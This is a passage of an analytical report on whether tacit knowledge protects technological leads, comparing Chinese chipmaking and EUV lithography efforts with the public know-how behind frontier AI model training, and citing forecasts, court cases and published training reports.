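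Sources disagree widely about these counts. The US Commerce Department said Huawei could make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while others spoke of millions. McGuire was inclined to trust the government's number. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, projected 805,000, but The Decoder reported that this relied on a stockpile of 2.9 million dies that TSMC had made and Huawei had acquired despite export controls. The department's and SemiAnalysis's figures may be closer than they look if the department counted only what Chinese fabs could produce. For 2026, Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* gave a target of up to 1.6 million dies, including inventory. At two dies per chip, that is up to 800,000 chips, about half of Epoch AI's estimate.

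Chips that Huawei builds from its stockpile of TSMC dies are not evidence of Chinese manufacturing skill. As Huawei uses up the stockpile, its output will become a better measure of what SMIC can do.

Analysts also disagree about what limits Huawei's output of Ascend AI chips. In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, the DIGITIMES commentators Liang and Li (2026) point to the shortage of advanced manufacturing capacity. Epoch AI thinks the immediate limit is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. It estimates that only about 240,000 of this year's Ascend chips use Chinese-made HBM, another 750,000 use slower memory, and the rest depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign parts.

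A rough calculation suggests that memory limits Huawei's AI chip output more than wafer capacity does. SemiAnalysis forecast in 2025 that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. Even if only a fifth of the Ascend 950's dies worked, Huawei would need only about a tenth of that capacity to make the number of 950s that Epoch AI estimates. The forecast may be too high, though, and the same wafers must also supply phone chips and more than a dozen other AI chip designers.

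Huawei says it is short of capacity. Its rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, said in September that the company could barely meet demand inside China, according to SETN's *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市*. Peddie (2026) called this a candid admission in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*. Huawei also brought its next training chip forward to early 2027, but SETN reported that the largest system planned for that generation had shrunk from 15,488 chips to 4,096.

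Chinese state media are more optimistic. Ma (2026), in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, reported record quarterly revenue of $3.19 billion at SMIC and quoted observers who called the move to domestic chips irreversible. The observers may be right about demand, but SMIC's revenue doesn't show how well its newest process works, because SMIC also sells many older kinds of chip and can raise prices during a shortage.

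### CXMT and advanced memory

CXMT is the main Chinese company trying to fill the gap in memory chips. It began with technology from Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in 2009, and hired experienced engineers from abroad. It now has 8 percent of the global DRAM market, according to Counterpoint Research, compared with 38 percent for Samsung, 29 percent for SK Hynix and 22 percent for Micron. In September it announced mass production on its fifth generation of DRAM technology, as Ma (2026) reported in *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*.

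HBM is harder because CXMT has to stack and connect the memory chips as well as make them. DIGITIMES reported in October 2025 that CXMT had sent Huawei samples of HBM3, a version the leading manufacturers introduced in 2022, and that analysts considered CXMT three to four years behind. Some sources said its yields were well below the best, while others said they were only slightly below Samsung's.

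News from 2026 is mixed. Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* said CXMT had missed its target of launching HBM3 in the first half of the year and had placed no orders for mass production. The Investor relayed a report that CXMT was making small quantities of HBM3E, the next version, for two Chinese chip designers to test. None of the companies has confirmed this. Both reports could be true, since a company can make samples of a product long before it can mass-produce it cheaply.

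The difficulty may be that CXMT has not yet had time to build the know-how. Tom's Hardware suggested that even with suitable memory chips, slow yield improvements in stacking and assembly could limit CXMT's supply. Epoch AI nevertheless expects CXMT to start 30,000 wafers a month for HBM by the end of 2026, up from 5,000 a year earlier, and 100,000 by the end of 2028. That growth would soon give CXMT far more practice.

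### Know-how in court

South Korean prosecutors say that some of CXMT's progress came from Samsung's technology. In February 2025 a Seoul trial court convicted a former Samsung manager of passing DRAM process technology to CXMT and sentenced him to seven years in prison. In December 2025 prosecutors charged ten more people, including former Samsung staff who had moved to CXMT. The prosecutors alleged that CXMT had used Samsung's technology to become, in 2023, the first company in China to mass-produce an advanced class of DRAM, and that this had cost Samsung trillions of won in sales.

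The conviction establishes that protected information reached CXMT, but not how much time it saved the company. Prosecutors estimated Samsung's loss in money, which cannot be converted into years. The cases also combine two kinds of transfer, since prosecutors say the company both acquired written information and hired people who knew how to use it.

The cases over TSMC's 2 nm process involve a supplier and a foreign rival, not a Chinese fab. In August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors charged three people with taking trade secrets, including a former TSMC engineer who had joined the Taiwanese unit of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese toolmaker. Prosecutors alleged that the three meant to help Tokyo Electron win orders for its machines. In December they also charged the unit with failing to prevent the offence. Tokyo Electron said it had dismissed an employee and had found no evidence that the information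 had gone any further.

In November 2025, TSMC also sued Lo Wei-jen, a former senior vice-president who had joined Intel, because it suspected he would pass on its secrets. Intel rejected the allegation. Courts can do little to stop an engineer from using judgment built up over twenty years, except bar the engineer from taking a job, as Taiwan's courts did with Liang.

### How many cases isolate tacit knowledge

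| Main cause of the result | Projects | Bearing on tacit knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of money or customers | HSMC, GlobalFoundries in Chengdu, GlobalFoundries at 7 nm | Almost none |
| Loss of equipment and suppliers' support | Fujian Jinhua | Weak, because machines and advice went together |
| A process that nobody had yet mastered | Intel at 10 nm | Experience did not prevent failure |
| Help from the owner of the process | GlobalFoundries at 14 nm, TSMC in Arizona | Fairly strong, but recipes moved too |
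| Experienced recruits, state money and restricted technology | SMIC, CXMT | Suggestive, but with many causes at once |
| Too early to judge | Rapidus | Potentially strong |

None of these ten cases isolates the effect of tacit knowledge. The 14 nm licence comes closest, but it succeeded, so it shows what help can add but not how long a company would take without that help. None of the projects had money, machines, customers and a complete written process and then failed because its staff were inexperienced. Such failures may be rare because investors and governments usually hire experienced people before they spend billions on a fab.

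SMIC is the most important case for export controls, and its record supports both sides of the debate. With experienced recruits and older machines, it reached 7 nm despite the restrictions, which suggests that a country with a large chip industry can acquire much of the missing know-how within a few years. Its low yields and small output are harder to interpret, because either inexperience or the lack of EUV machines could explain them. More experienced engineers would probably get more working chips from the same machines, but TSMC's engineers would also do worse without EUV.

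## Rebuilding the machines that print chips

The Dutch government has never let ASML sell an EUV machine to China, so Chinese companies must build their own or keep using older immersion DUV machines, as SMIC does. If tacit knowledge protects any part of the chip supply chain for decades, that part is probably lithography.

Forecasts about lithography often disagree because some are about prototypes and others are about machines for volume production. A prototype only has to produce the right light, or perhaps a few chips, under controlled conditions, while a production machine has to print accurately for months at a speed and cost that a fab can accept. ASML built its first working EUV prototype in 2001, but the first commercial chips made with EUV did not appear until 2019, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025).

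### What an EUV machine has to do

An immersion DUV machine prints with light at a wavelength of 193 nm, focused by lenses. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, which allows finer patterns, but air and glass absorb it, so the machine has to keep the light in a vacuum and direct it with mirrors. TrendForce (2025) estimated that the light source, optics, mask (the plate that carries the circuit pattern) and vacuum environment each needed about ten years of work to approach volume production.

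To make the light, a laser hits droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second and turns them into plasma at about 200,000°C. The mirrors absorb much of this light. *Today and Future of High Power EUV Source* (Mizoguchi, 2025) puts the reflectivity of each mirror at about 68 percent, so only about 2 percent of the light would be left after ten mirrors.

An EUV machine with a weak light source prints wafers slowly. Chipmakers said they needed a 250-watt source to print 125 wafers an hour, CDRinfo reported. ASML reached that level in volume production in 2018, although the industry had hoped to be using EUV in the early 2010s.

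The mirrors must also be extremely smooth. According to *ASML’s Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026), if a mirror were as large as Germany, its surface could deviate by only a tenth of a millimetre. The machine must move the mask back and forth, accelerating it as hard as a car that reaches 100 kilometres per hour in a fraction of a second.

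### Why the whole is harder than the parts

Gilli and colleagues argue that the main difficulty is getting such parts to work together, rather than making them. The laser gives off heat and the moving mask causes vibration, and either can disturb the mirrors, so a machine with an excellent laser and excellent mirrors can still ruin wafers. Each part has to keep working for months despite disturbances from all the others. Even vibration from passing traffic can spoil the pattern unless engineers isolate the machine from it.

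Gilli and colleagues describe this work, called systems integration, as closer to an art than to a science that anyone has written down. ASML gives each supplier a specification, tests the part with the others and revises the specification until the parts work together. A rival that stole the final specifications would have the results of this process but probably not the reasons for them, the same problem Pakistan had with its stolen centrifuge plans.

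The often-quoted figure of 100,000 components covers only the larger units. With the parts inside them, the total is roughly 700,000, from about 5,000 suppliers. Many of these parts are presumably ordinary, so the count is a poor measure of how hard the machine is to rebuild, but any of them can cause a fault that appears elsewhere.

ASML has also tied its most important suppliers to itself. Low and colleagues report that ASML bought Cymer, which made its light sources, in 2013 and owns 24.9 percent of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes its mirrors. That subsidiary works only for ASML, and ASML's contracts bar its core suppliers from supplying EUV components to anyone else.

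A finished machine needs constant adjustment, spare parts and software updates. Roughly 10,000 ASML support engineers work twelve-hour shifts, day and night, in its customers' fabs. A new engineer trains for almost a year, at centres in Taiwan, the United States and Germany, before working on a machine unsupervised. Gilli and colleagues describe one engineer who felt a barely noticeable distortion in a cooling hose. If the hose had burst, the whole machine would have stopped.

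A year is short, which suggests that people can learn much of this skill quickly when they have experienced colleagues and working machines. A Chinese company would have neither at first, so its first support engineers would have to learn from the faults of a machine that nobody fully understood.

### What a diverted machine would be worth

In June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML executives that Washington believed an EUV machine could be operating in China. ASML denied it. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the US government has published no evidence and did not tell Bloomberg, which broke the story, whether it had any. ASML also said it had never shipped any part specially designed for an EUV machine to China. The Dutch foreign ministry said it enforced its licensing rules strictly, according to *ASML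 denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China* (Shah, Dey and Peverieri).

ASML argues that a diversion would be nearly impossible to hide. An EUV machine weighs about 180 tonnes, ASML makes few of them, and they need regular servicing. The need for servicing is good evidence that nobody in China is running such a machine at full production, but weaker evidence that nobody is studying one, since engineers can take apart a machine that doesn't work.

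Gilli and colleagues wrote their essay in response to the accusation. They accept that an ASML machine, stolen drawings or hired engineers could speed up work on particular parts and reveal some of the company's design choices. But the engineers would each know about their own parts of the machine, and none of these sources would supply the experience of making the parts work together, the relationships with suppliers or the ability to keep the machine running.

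Gilli and colleagues say that China will not copy EUV machines "within a policy-relevant timeframe", but they don't say how many years that is. As evidence, they point out that China has not caught up even with the immersion DUV machines of the late 2000s. But Chinese toolmakers also had few customers while local fabs could buy from ASML, which may explain part of the lag.

They even suggest that Western governments encourage China to spend its engineers' time copying technologies that it cannot in practice reproduce. This would work only if the engineers learned little from failing, but research on absorptive capacity suggests they would learn a lot.

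### Resists, masks and inspection

If a Chinese company built a good EUV machine, a fab would still need other equipment and materials to print advanced chips with it. Most EUV photoresists come from a few Japanese companies, and Tokyo Electron has essentially the whole market for the machines that apply and develop them. Two or three companies make the blank plates for EUV masks, and another Japanese company, Lasertec, has a near-monopoly on inspecting the masks with EUV light.

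Gilli and colleagues argue that these products pose the integration problem again. A resist has to respond to the right amount of light, leave clean edges, and not release molecules that dirty the mirrors, so its manufacturer has to test it with the lithography machine and with the manufacturing steps before and after it. A country replacing everything at once would have to adjust a new resist to a new machine while both were still changing, and when a wafer failed, engineers would have more possible causes to check.

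Low and colleagues report that Chinese producers have less than 1 percent of the market even for the resists used with DUV light, and have barely begun research on EUV resists. But China can start learning to build the machine before it has replaced every supplier. A Chinese company could use Japanese resist during development, as long as Japan kept selling it, and work on its own resist later.

### The Shenzhen prototype

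In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret government project in Shenzhen had built an EUV prototype. Two people with knowledge of the project said the team completed it early that year and that it produced EUV light but had made no working chips. The machine filled nearly an entire factory floor because the engineers, after failing to match the size of ASML's, made theirs many times larger to get more power.

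Former ASML engineers built the machine by studying ASML's own. Many were recently retired and born in China, and some worked under false names. Since 2019 China had offered chip experts from abroad signing bonuses starting at 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). Reuters' sources said copying the machines would have been nearly impossible without these engineers' knowledge. This fits a small 2021 survey, cited by Low and colleagues, in which seven chip experts rated skilled people about as important to Chinese toolmakers as money, blueprints and machines to inspect combined.

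The project also salvaged parts from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand. These parts came through other owners, so ASML could be right that it never shipped EUV parts to China. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and put them back together while cameras film their desks, and they earn bonuses for success. Because the project had both the hired engineers and the parts, the prototype does not show what those engineers could have done without the parts, or what local engineers could have done with the parts alone.

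The mirrors are the largest remaining weakness. Reuters' sources said the prototype lagged behind ASML's machines mainly because the researchers had struggled to get optics like those from Zeiss. A Chinese optics institute in Changchun had brought the EUV light into the machine's optical system, but the optics still needed much refinement.

Secrecy may be another weakness. Huawei coordinates thousands of engineers on the project across many companies and institutes, and one source said it kept its own teams isolated from one another. If integration is the hardest problem, teams that cannot discuss how their parts interact will probably learn more slowly.

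The government aims to produce working chips on the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Neither date refers to volume production. In March 2025, TrendForce (2025) relayed a rumour that a Chinese EUV machine would enter trial production that year and full manufacturing in 2026, but by August 2026 the prototype had made no chips.

### Advantages and handicaps of coming second

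A follower knows that commercial EUV is possible and roughly how to do it. Decades of published research cover the basic approach. ASML first tried to make the light with liquid xenon and later switched to tin, so Chinese engineers can start with tin. Low and colleagues point out that this knowledge saves a follower from dead ends but does not necessarily make the remaining engineering easier.

Money is probably not the main constraint. ASML spent more than €6 billion on EUV research over 17 years, according to EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026). The third phase of China's national chip investment fund aims to spend $48 billion across the industry, and lithography is one of its named targets. ASML's suppliers also had to decide whether EUV would ever be profitable, while Chinese suppliers know that it is and that their government wants it. Low and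 colleagues add that AI may speed up the software and simulation work.

China's main handicap is a lack of experienced partners. Zeiss and Trumpf, which makes the lasers, already led their fields when ASML began work on EUV. Many of the Chinese suppliers grew out of university research and have sold little commercially. ASML also had demanding customers in Intel, Samsung and TSMC, which all invested in the company. A TSMC director described the EUV engineers at TSMC and ASML as "one team". SMIC's engineers have less experience with the newest processes, so they may find it harder to tell whether a lithography machine or some other step has ruined a wafer.

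Chinese fabs have also been reluctant to use domestic machines. The oldest Chinese lithography company, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), built a prototype machine for 90 nm chips in 2011 but has sold almost no such machines. A Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that no manufacturer had dared to run one in its fab. Without that use, SMEE could not find the faults that appear only in production.

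Chinese fabs are buying more domestic machines for etching, cleaning and adding material because export controls are removing the foreign alternative. The memory-chip maker YMTC once got about half its equipment from American suppliers and is moving towards fabs with mostly Chinese machines, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). A government can also order a fab to try a domestic lithography machine, but that doesn't guarantee good yields.

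### Other ways to make the light

China could also develop a different light source from ASML's. A group at Tsinghua University wants to produce EUV light with a particle accelerator and has reportedly received money for a test site. Gilli and colleagues think investing in this kind of new technology is China's most rational bet, because ASML's long experience with tin droplets would matter less.

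TrendForce reports that the American start-up xLight is developing a different accelerator-based source and expects a working prototype by 2028. Such sources are too large for an ordinary fab, and no established company supplies them. A third approach makes the plasma with an electrical discharge, and a team in Harbin announced such a source in early 2025. TechInsights' *China's EUV "DeepSeek Moment"* judged that a Chinese discharge source was a version of Western technology from 15 years earlier and was 20 times less powerful.

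A new light source would replace only one part of the machine. The mirrors, masks and resists would still be necessary, and so would the work of fitting them together. ASML would keep its lead in those areas.

### A forecast from ASML's own history

In June 2026, Low and colleagues made the most explicit public forecast of when China will reach two milestones: large-scale commercial use of Chinese immersion DUV machines that can make 7 nm chips, and of Chinese EUV machines that can make 5 nm chips. They assumed that China would take as long to reach each milestone as ASML and the rest of the industry had.

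They did this in two ways. The *industry-level* method starts from the year in which serious development began. The *product-level* method matches China's best current machine to an old ASML machine and counts from there. For each, they chose an early and a late estimate:

| Milestone and method | Time taken originally | Chinese starting point | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUV, industry, early | 30 years, from the first DUV research machine (1988) to 7 nm production (2018) | SMEE founded, 2002 | 2032 |
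| DUV, industry, late | 27 years, from ASML's first DUV machine (1991) to 7 nm production (2018) | SMEE's first similar machine, 2011 | 2038 |
| DUV, product, early | 8 years, from ASML's 2007 machines to one capable of 7 nm (2015) | 28 nm prototype, 2025 | 2033 |
| DUV, product, late | 11 years, from ASML's 2007 machines to 7 nm production (2018) | 28 nm prototype, 2025 | 2036 |
| EUV, industry, early | 23 years, from a research consortium (1997) to 5 nm production (2020) | "Made in China 2025" plan, 2015 | 2038 |
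| EUV, industry, late | 23 years, as above | Major commercial effort, 2021 | 2044 |
| EUV, product, early | 12 years, from ASML's 2008 demonstration machine to 5 nm production (2020) | Shenzhen prototype, 2025 | 2037 |
| EUV, product, late | 14 years, from ASML's 2006 demonstration machine to 5 nm production (2020) | Shenzhen prototype, 2025 | 2039 |

Both methods give a midpoint of about 2035 for immersion DUV. For EUV, the industry method gives 2041 and the product method gives 2038. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both methods rely on ASML's history and end with the same production dates at TSMC.

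Low and colleagues acknowledge that they have only one example for EUV. It is ASML, the company that turned EUV into a commercial product. Nikon and Canon failed, so ASML's timetable shows how long success took but not how likely it was.

Part of the 27 years reflects the pace of the market more than technical difficulty. Nobody in 1991 was trying to reach 7 nm as fast as possible, because ASML's customers wanted each new generation only when they could sell the chips. A follower with a fixed goal and government funding might go faster. But every country that built an atomic bomb after the United States took longer than the Americans had, so it is not obviously pessimistic to assume that a follower would take just as long.

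The forecast also depends on which ASML machine the Shenzhen prototype resembles. If it is closer to ASML's first working prototype of 2001 than to the later demonstration machines, the gap to 5 nm production is 19 years and the forecast becomes 2044. Low and colleagues treat their dates as a starting point to adjust, and argue that anyone who predicts commercial machines in the 2020s needs strong reasons.

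### What other forecasters expect

In a March 2026 interview, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis was more optimistic about China's progress, expecting fully domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. His DUV date is at least two years earlier than the range in the table. His EUV forecast may not conflict with the table, because "pre-commercial" can cover a long period. Low and colleagues point out that the term could describe ASML's own machines from 2006 to 2019. A Chinese machine that entered that stage in 2030 and progressed at ASML's pace would reach commercial production in about 2043, while one already near the end of the stage in 2030 would need only about another year.

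The same problem affects prediction websites. The median forecast in Metaculus' *When will China manufacture extreme ultraviolet lithography equipment domestically?* (2023) was November 2027 in summer 2025. That is a decade before the earliest EUV date in the table, but a single working prototype might be enough to resolve the question.

RAND's *How to Forecast China’s Lithography Leap* compared a panel of experts with a crowd of forecasters as ways to predict whether China could produce advanced lithography machines by 2026 and by 2030. According to ThinkTankWeekly's summary (2026), both groups identified similar influences, but the experts, who had stressed how little time China had, were slightly more accurate. The 2030 forecasts can't be scored yet, so this small advantage is weak evidence about which group is better at long-run prediction.

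In September 2026, the bank UBS expected China to produce immersion DUV machines in high volume within two to five years, but probably no EUV machines within ten. It compared China's abilities to ASML's in about 2004. UBS relied partly on a surge in Chinese patents, but patents are weak evidence of production skill.

Company leaders give similar figures. The head of Zeiss put the EUV gap at about 15 years, according to *Machine EUV* (Rahmoune, 2026). ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in a November interview that without EUV, China's advanced chip technology was 10 to 15 years behind (快科技, *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远*, 2026). ASML gave the same range in 2024. If both of ASML's estimates are right, China advanced over those two years, but the frontier moved just as fast.

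Fouquet has a commercial interest here because ASML wants to keep selling older machines to China. He said that cutting China off completely could push its companies to develop their own technology. He also said that the DUV machines ASML now sells there use a 2015 platform, eight generations behind its latest. ASML expects to deliver about 65 EUV machines in 2026, up from 44 in 2025, and more than 80 in 2027. Each one adds to its engineers' experience as well as its revenue.

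### From prototypes to production

In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, displayed an EUV light source that it said produced more than 15 watts, ran for over 100 hours and contained 90 percent Chinese components. Staff at the exhibition thought mass production was three to five years away, but that estimate covered only the light source. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* stressed that a light source is not a complete lithography machine.

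ASML used 250-watt light sources for volume production in 2018 and demonstrated a 1,000-watt source in 2025. Comparing these figures directly with Langdao's 15 watts would be misleading, because Langdao has not said where in the system it measured the light, and readings are higher before the optics absorb some of it. Still, Langdao's product page calls the source low-power. The high share of Chinese components may matter more than the wattage, since the Shenzhen prototype depended on foreign parts.

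Korean experts told Jo that such announcements may serve other purposes. Ahn Jin-ho, who studies EUV at Hanyang University, thought China might want to persuade Washington that its restrictions were pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University said state-backed projects were under pressure to show results. Ahn also said a Chinese DUV machine had attracted attention a few years earlier, but he had yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production.

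The DUV machines that went into production in the summer of 2026 are closer to practical use. The Straits Times identified the manufacturer as Aishengna, a state-owned company founded in 2023 that has absorbed teams from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a company linked to Huawei. Merging the teams reduces competition somewhat but puts more of China's scarce lithography experience in one organisation. Aishengna planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, and to deliver the first ones to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT.

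Reuters' source called this mass production, but also said the machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's. Gilli and colleagues consider it still in development. JP Morgan analysts said volume manufacturing depends on yield, speed, reliability and overlay (how accurately the machine lines up each layer with the one below) over thousands of wafers. Aishengna has published no figures for any of these.

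The news changes the DUV forecast only a little. Low and colleagues had already expected Yuliangsheng to have a machine like ASML's 2009 model by 2027. If Aishengna's machine is as good as that model, it is about a year early, and the product-level method gives 2032 to 2035 instead of 2033 to 2036.

Low and colleagues consider the use of domestic machines in real fabs one of the most valuable signs to watch, far more valuable than any announcement. If SMIC uses its share of the first five machines to print wafers for sale, its engineers and Aishengna's can start finding faults together, as engineers at TSMC and ASML did.

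## What know-how frontier model training needs

Engineers who train AI models also learn by finding faults, but they do most of their work in software, which they can record and copy exactly. Some of their knowledge is public, some is secret but written down in code, logs and internal documents, and some is judgment that people gain only by training models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish little about their methods, so most of the public record comes from developers behind the frontier and is better evidence of what a follower needs than of what the leaders know.

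### Choosing the data

A developer first gathers text and computer code, filters out the worst of it and decides how much of each kind to use. The model then learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word).

Developers tend to publish less about their data than about the design of their models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its latest models, gives the number of layers, the learning rates and dozens of other settings. Its description of the data is less than a page long. It gives only broad categories, such as web pages and long documents, and a total of more than 32 trillion tokens, so a reader could not assemble the same collection. DeepSeek presumably has the exact mixture on file, which would make it a trade secret rather than tacit knowledge.

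A few developers publish everything behind their models. The American nonprofit Ai2 released every stage, checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) and piece of data behind the models in *Olmo 3* (2025). *K2-Horizon* (2026), from a university in Abu Dhabi, came with 21.6 terabytes of training data for six models and the programs that prepared the data. A follower can therefore get a working training recipe, but not the one the leading developers use.

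Adapting a published training recipe still takes judgment. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how the company, which hosts open AI models, trained a small model called SmolLM3. Its engineers believe that data matters more than any other choice and that intuition is a poor guide to it. Scientific papers, for example, can make small models worse, even though they seem like ideal training material. Published research recommended that a quarter of the data be computer code. When the engineers tried this, the model's scores on English tests fell, and they settled on 10 percent.

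### Small experiments before the large run

Because nobody can reliably predict which choices will work, developers test them on small models or short runs. Hugging Face ran more than 100 experiments for SmolLM3. A basic one used eight chips for a day and a half, about a thousandth of the main run's computing. Experiments and debugging together took 161,280 chip-hours, compared with 276,480 for the main run.

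The larger the final model, the less it resembles the small models developers use to test changes. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has a trillion parameters, but Hugging Face reports that Moonshot ran some of its experiments on a model with 3 billion. Hugging Face's engineers reject a change that hurts performance at small scale, but if a change helps, they test it for longer before trusting it.

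The results can also be ambiguous. To decide how much text its largest model should process before each update, the K2-Horizon team ran tests on three small models. Halving the amount reduced errors on the training text by 3 to 5 percent. On text the models had not seen, the improvement was about 1 percent or less, and one model did slightly worse. The team halved the amount anyway. Anyone can now copy that choice, but the report cannot show whether it was right for a model hundreds of times larger.

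Published reports also leave out most of the failures. Lewis Tunstall, who worked on the playbook, says in the abstract of his lecture *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs* that most of the decisions that mattered never reach the final paper. A rival with a developer's internal records of failed experiments would avoid repeating them. Those records are explicit knowledge, and a developer can keep them secret without anyone noticing the omission.

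### Keeping the large run alive

In late 2021 Meta trained OPT-175B, a model meant to match OpenAI's GPT-3, on 992 chips. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller et al., 2022) reports that hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts over two months, and estimates that they forced more than 70 automatic ones. At other times the loss, a measure of the model's prediction errors, suddenly rose and did not recover. Engineers then restarted from an earlier saved copy of the model, chosen because certain internal measurements still looked healthy, and lowered the learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the model. At one point they switched to a different training algorithm, but progress stalled and they switched back.

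Meta explained in *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* that it published the engineers' daily logbook so other researchers could build on the work more easily. Lockwood writes in *OPT-175B* that the logbook is 114 pages long and estimates that the training run made progress only 52 to 59 percent of the time.

Meta did much better with Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days, 419 of them unexpected. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 78 percent of the unexpected interruptions. Even so, the chips did useful work more than 90 percent of the time. This percentage and the earlier one were calculated differently and for different chips, but the gap between them is large. In the meantime, Meta had built tools to diagnose faults and restart faster.

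By 2026 the K2-Horizon team had automated part of what Meta's engineers did by hand. Every half hour a program checked the recent loss and, if it had stayed too high, returned the run to an earlier checkpoint. The team's largest model went through 40 substantial rollbacks, some of them automatic. People still had to set the threshold for the loss, and they would need to set a new one for a model with a different normal range.

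Rollbacks did not solve DeepSeek's problem, because the loss kept jumping. Its engineers found two techniques that stabilised training and published both, but admitted that they did not fully understand why either worked. A follower can still copy them, as Intel's factories copied the length of a hose, but cannot know whether the techniques will work on a much larger model.

The clearest public example of judgment is how Hugging Face diagnosed a fault in training SmolLM3. After about a trillion tokens, the model was doing worse than an older, smaller Hugging Face model had at the same point, though its loss looked normal. The engineers had already tested nearly every other difference between the two models, so they suspected the method that split the new one across several chips. They found that the chips were all using the same random seed, when each should have had its own. They found the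 fault in one day, corrected it with a few lines of code, and restarted the run.

A team training its first model would have had no older model to compare it with, and might have finished the month-long run without knowing that anything was wrong. Open releases now partly solve this problem. K2-Horizon, for example, includes 380 checkpoints that a newcomer can compare with its own model during training.

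### Post-training and running the model

After the large run, a model can continue a text but is not yet a useful assistant. In post-training, developers show it examples of good answers and then have it attempt tasks, and a program or another model scores the results. The outline of this stage is public. DeepSeek and the K2-Horizon team both trained separate versions of a model for subjects such as mathematics or search and then combined them. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang et al., 2026) describes the system DeepSeek uses to give models isolated computers to practise on. The practice tasks and scoring programs exist as files, so a developer can keep them secret.

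A post-training recipe that works for one model may fail for another. When the K2-Horizon team applied its mathematics training to its smallest model, the variety of the model's answers collapsed, and the team had to alternate between training it on mathematics and on coding. Hugging Face's engineers discovered one bug only by chatting with their model. Their software had deleted every system message (the standing instructions that tell an assistant how to behave) from the training examples.

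The developer must then run the model cheaply enough for many people to use it. With very long inputs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 27 percent as much computation per token as its predecessor and 10 percent as much memory for its record of the text so far. The report explains how, and describes three ways to store part of that record on disk. The best choice depends on how people use the service, so a company with many customers can learn things that would be unavailable to a laboratory without any. These savings weaken the compute chokepoint a little, since the same chips can serve more users or generate more practice answers for the next model.

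### How easily an insight spreads

Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study, examine how developers could protect this know-how. They define algorithmic insights as new techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve AI systems. The definition covers training, post-training and running a model, but leaves out raw data and model weights. They name four properties that affect how hard an insight is to protect:

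- **Size and complexity.** A person can memorise a short idea, but not a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code.
- **Access.** The more employees need an insight for their work, the more ways it can get out.
- **Medium.** An insight may be in code, in documents or only in people's heads, and is often in all of them at once.
- **Observability.** Users could see for themselves that some models reason before they answer, whereas a subtle training trick may leave no visible trace.

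An insight's value to a rival also depends on whether it works on other models and hardware, and on how long it gives an advantage. That may be weeks or years, depending on how soon someone improves on the insight or discovers it independently.

The study draws on a May 2025 workshop in San Francisco and follow-up interviews. Twenty experts in AI research and security took part, half of them in person. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong connection between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. Their main example is the attention mechanism, which one researcher could explain to another in a casual conversation, though it is part of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The experts worried more about people, including employees who reveal things by accident, than about purely technical attacks.

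These are expert opinions, and the study does not estimate how much time any particular leak would save. But they suggest that tacit knowledge does little to protect the best ideas in AI. An idea that can be passed on in a conversation is at most what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge.

A developer can limit leaks by dividing its staff into groups that do not share their work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that the strictest forms of this would be hard on AI researchers, who often need to combine insights from several areas. China's secret lithography project isolates its teams and may have a similar problem.

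A rival that obtains an insight also needs chips, data and capable engineers to use it. Unlike stolen weights, an insight might then improve every model the rival trains.

### Turning practice into manuals

Hugging Face wrote its playbook because polished research papers leave out the debugging and dead ends. An earlier Hugging Face manual drew on more than 4,000 experiments with up to 512 chips, according to The Decoder's *Hugging Face explains how train large AI models in the "Ultra-Scale Playbook"*. In August 2026 Sam Foreman of Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre, taught a course for supercomputer users who might never have trained a large language model. His slides, *Pretraining LLMs* (2026), which he describes as lessons learned, cover how to start a training run and keep it going when hardware fails.

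Developers also gain know-how by starting from someone else's design. Moonshot based Kimi K2 on the architecture of an earlier DeepSeek model. Hugging Face's engineers advise newcomers to build on an existing architecture too, because a team that starts from scratch has to rediscover every problem itself. The engineers think two or three people with enough chips could now do the main training run for a model like Llama 3, but that small team would be downloading software and data that many other people had prepared.

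More of the know-how has been written down for model training than for chipmaking. Several AI developers publish their whole training process, partly for reputation and partly because they want others to build on their work. These instructions are also easier to apply than those for chipmaking, because training involves few physical tolerances and a newcomer can run exactly the same code as the original team. Physical conditions still matter a little. Meta noticed that its chips' speed varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day because of the midday heat.

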